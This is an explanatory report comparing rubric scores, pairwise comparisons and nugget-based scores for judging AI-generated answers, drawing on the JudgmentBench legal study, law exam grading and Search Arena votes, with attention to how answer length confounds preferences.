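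All these results treat the answers described as excellent in the prompt as the better ones. Yang and colleagues chose this approach because defining quality with a rubric or with people's preferences would have meant assuming that one of the methods they were testing was better. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience also reviewed several ways of creating the differences in quality and considered this one realistic.

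However, the other check was itself a comparison, in which GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one 69 times out of 100 and the good one over the intermediate one 67 times. So before the lawyers started, the researchers had evidence that a comparison could distinguish the three levels, but no similar evidence for the rubrics. Nobody showed independently that the excellent answers would serve a client better.

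The results by seniority give another reason for doubt. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the answer intended to be better in 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 56%. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. But if the intended order reflected what experts value, the most experienced lawyers should follow it at least as closely as the others. The prompt may have produced differences that impress junior lawyers more than senior ones.

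Length is the most obvious candidate. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the answer intended to be better was also longer, so a judge who only counted words would have done far better than the lawyers. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 300 further comparisons by 12 of the lawyers. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version of the weaker one would have about 1,400. The lawyers chose the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs before the change and in 43.7% after it.

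If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two results. Length would then account for roughly two thirds of its original advantage, though the uncertainty is wide. The 57% is not far above the 54.2% that the rubrics achieved. The comparison method's lead depends heavily on length, which may or may not be a sign of quality. This does not show that the methods are equally good, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

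It isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful analysis along with the extra words.

### What the legal rubrics measured

The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences between the answers. On individual criteria, answers from two different levels received the same points about three quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, the higher-level answer outscored the lower-level one only slightly more often than the reverse. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned the six qualities in the prompt, predominantly completeness, which might explain these results.

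If answers at all three levels contained most of the required points, their completeness scores should be similar, even if one answer was much better argued. The low correlation would then show that coverage was a poor measure of overall quality on these tasks, but not that the rubrics measured coverage badly. The study can't fully establish this, because the prompt also called for answers that differed in completeness, and lawyers who scored the same answer with the same rubric agreed only moderately.

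GPT-5.4's rubric scores show how a total can hide a real difference. On average, it gave the intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points in penalties, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The longer answers earned more credit but also contained more mistakes, or at least more for the judge to object to. Without the penalties, the model's scores matched the intended order much better. That doesn't prove the penalties were wrong, since a client might well prefer a shorter memo with fewer errors. For the human lawyers, removing the penalties made little difference.

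All eight model judges the researchers tried did better when comparing answers than when scoring them against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended better answer in 89% of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did. However, a judge that strongly favoured longer answers would get the same result.

All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues tested such mixed answers with GPT-5.4 and found a similar advantage for comparison, 58% against 45%, but they didn't repeat the test with lawyers.

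Evidence from real students' work is less favourable to comparison. Nagl describes a study of 205 scripts from four US law school examinations. When GPT-5 graded them using the professor's rubric, its scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93. Agreement did not improve when it compared scripts in pairs using the same rubric. The professors' grades are not a neutral standard, since each rubric described what that professor wanted. But students often differ in which issues they spot, and a list of points is well suited to detecting those differences.

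*JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that totals from expert rubrics can fail to reflect an overall difference that lawyers notice when they see two answers together. It is much weaker evidence that comparison identifies the better legal work, and it offers little evidence about which method is better at detecting a missing point.

### Nugget scores and users' choices

The people who ask the questions can also judge the overall quality of the answers. In Search Arena, a public website, users enter a question, read answers from two AI systems that search the web, and vote for the better answer or a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested whether users prefer the answer with more nuggets.

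The researchers used AutoNuggetizer, the TREC software, on 5,103 single-question conversations. For each question, GPT-4.1 listed about 12 nuggets, drawn from the web pages the systems had found and from the two answers being compared. Unlike TREC's main score, each answer's score included okay nuggets and partial support. The researchers counted a tie if the two scores differed by no more than 0.07.

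They also had GPT-4.1 choose the better answer directly, without a list. The table covers the roughly 3,475 cases in which the user picked a winner.

| Result | Nugget scores | GPT-4.1's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the user | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| Opposite winner | 23.5% | 31.7% |
| Tie | 22.9% | 2.2% |

With three possible results, 53.6% is well above chance, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues consider it remarkable for a score based only on facts, which ignores how an answer reads, how it is organised and how it presents its sources. The overall judge picked the user's favourite more often, but mainly because it rarely declared a tie. When each method named a winner, the nugget scores agreed with the user in 69.5% of cases and the overall judge in 67.6%. The nugget method may have had the easier cases, since it left the closest ones undecided.

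Agreement between nugget scores and users' votes varied with the type of question. The answer with the higher nugget score lost the user's vote for 15% of questions that needed a lot of knowledge and 19% of ambiguous ones. In one example, the user had typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered history and nutrition, and the other covered varieties and ways to cook them. The user chose the second, although the first had the higher nugget score. The nugget list could not reflect what this user wanted to know, because the only evidence of it was the user's vote.

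The researchers got almost the same agreement when they built the nugget lists from the two answers alone. This method is useful when web pages are unavailable, but the list may favour the longer answer, which usually contributes more facts. If users also prefer longer answers, some of the agreement could come from length rather than useful content, a possibility the study did not test.

Users' votes are also a doubtful standard for completeness, because people won't notice a missing warning about a danger they have never heard of. If someone votes for a friendly, well-organised reply that doesn't mention chlorine gas, a rubric that scores that reply lower is right. Votes are more useful for finding criteria that users don't care about.

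### What each method gives up

An overall rating lets an expert consider anything in an answer, including how well its parts fit together, but it does not explain the score. In the heart ultrasound study, the global rating gave physicians no feedback beyond the total, whereas the checklist could show which views or techniques had caused trouble. An overall rating also depends on who gives it, as the 53 essay readers showed.

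Comparison makes the expert's task easier, but the result is only relative. If two answers both fail to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, a physician can still choose the better one, and a model that always wins such comparisons will top the ranking without ever giving safe advice. Nagl points out that a student's rank among other scripts can change with the group, so it is not a fixed grade, and that a preference alone gives the student no reasons.

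Unlike a vote for one of two answers, a rubric can show what is missing. If a model's answers score 0.60, the developer can look up the missing points and may find that most of them are warnings, or that most come from one kind of question. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues add that a nugget may be missing because the system did not find the right document or because the model did not use it, and each fault needs a different repair.

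The tradeoff is that a key-point rubric misses whatever its writer didn't foresee and most of what makes one presentation of the same facts clearer than another. It can detect an omission only if the missing point is on its list.

Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide people's comparisons instead of producing a score. This might help judges who know little about the subject, but the surgeons in Regehr and colleagues' study gave no better overall ratings after filling in a checklist. With experts, keeping the overall judgment separate from the rubric score may be more useful. The expert decides which answer is better without seeing the rubric, and someone else scores the answers against it. The evaluator then looks closely at the answers on which the two disagree most.

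Nagl reports that researchers reviewed the largest differences between the professors' grades and the model's on the US law examinations and found mistakes by both. In the mould example, if a builder preferred Answer A, the evaluator would reread Answer D and find the advice about steam.
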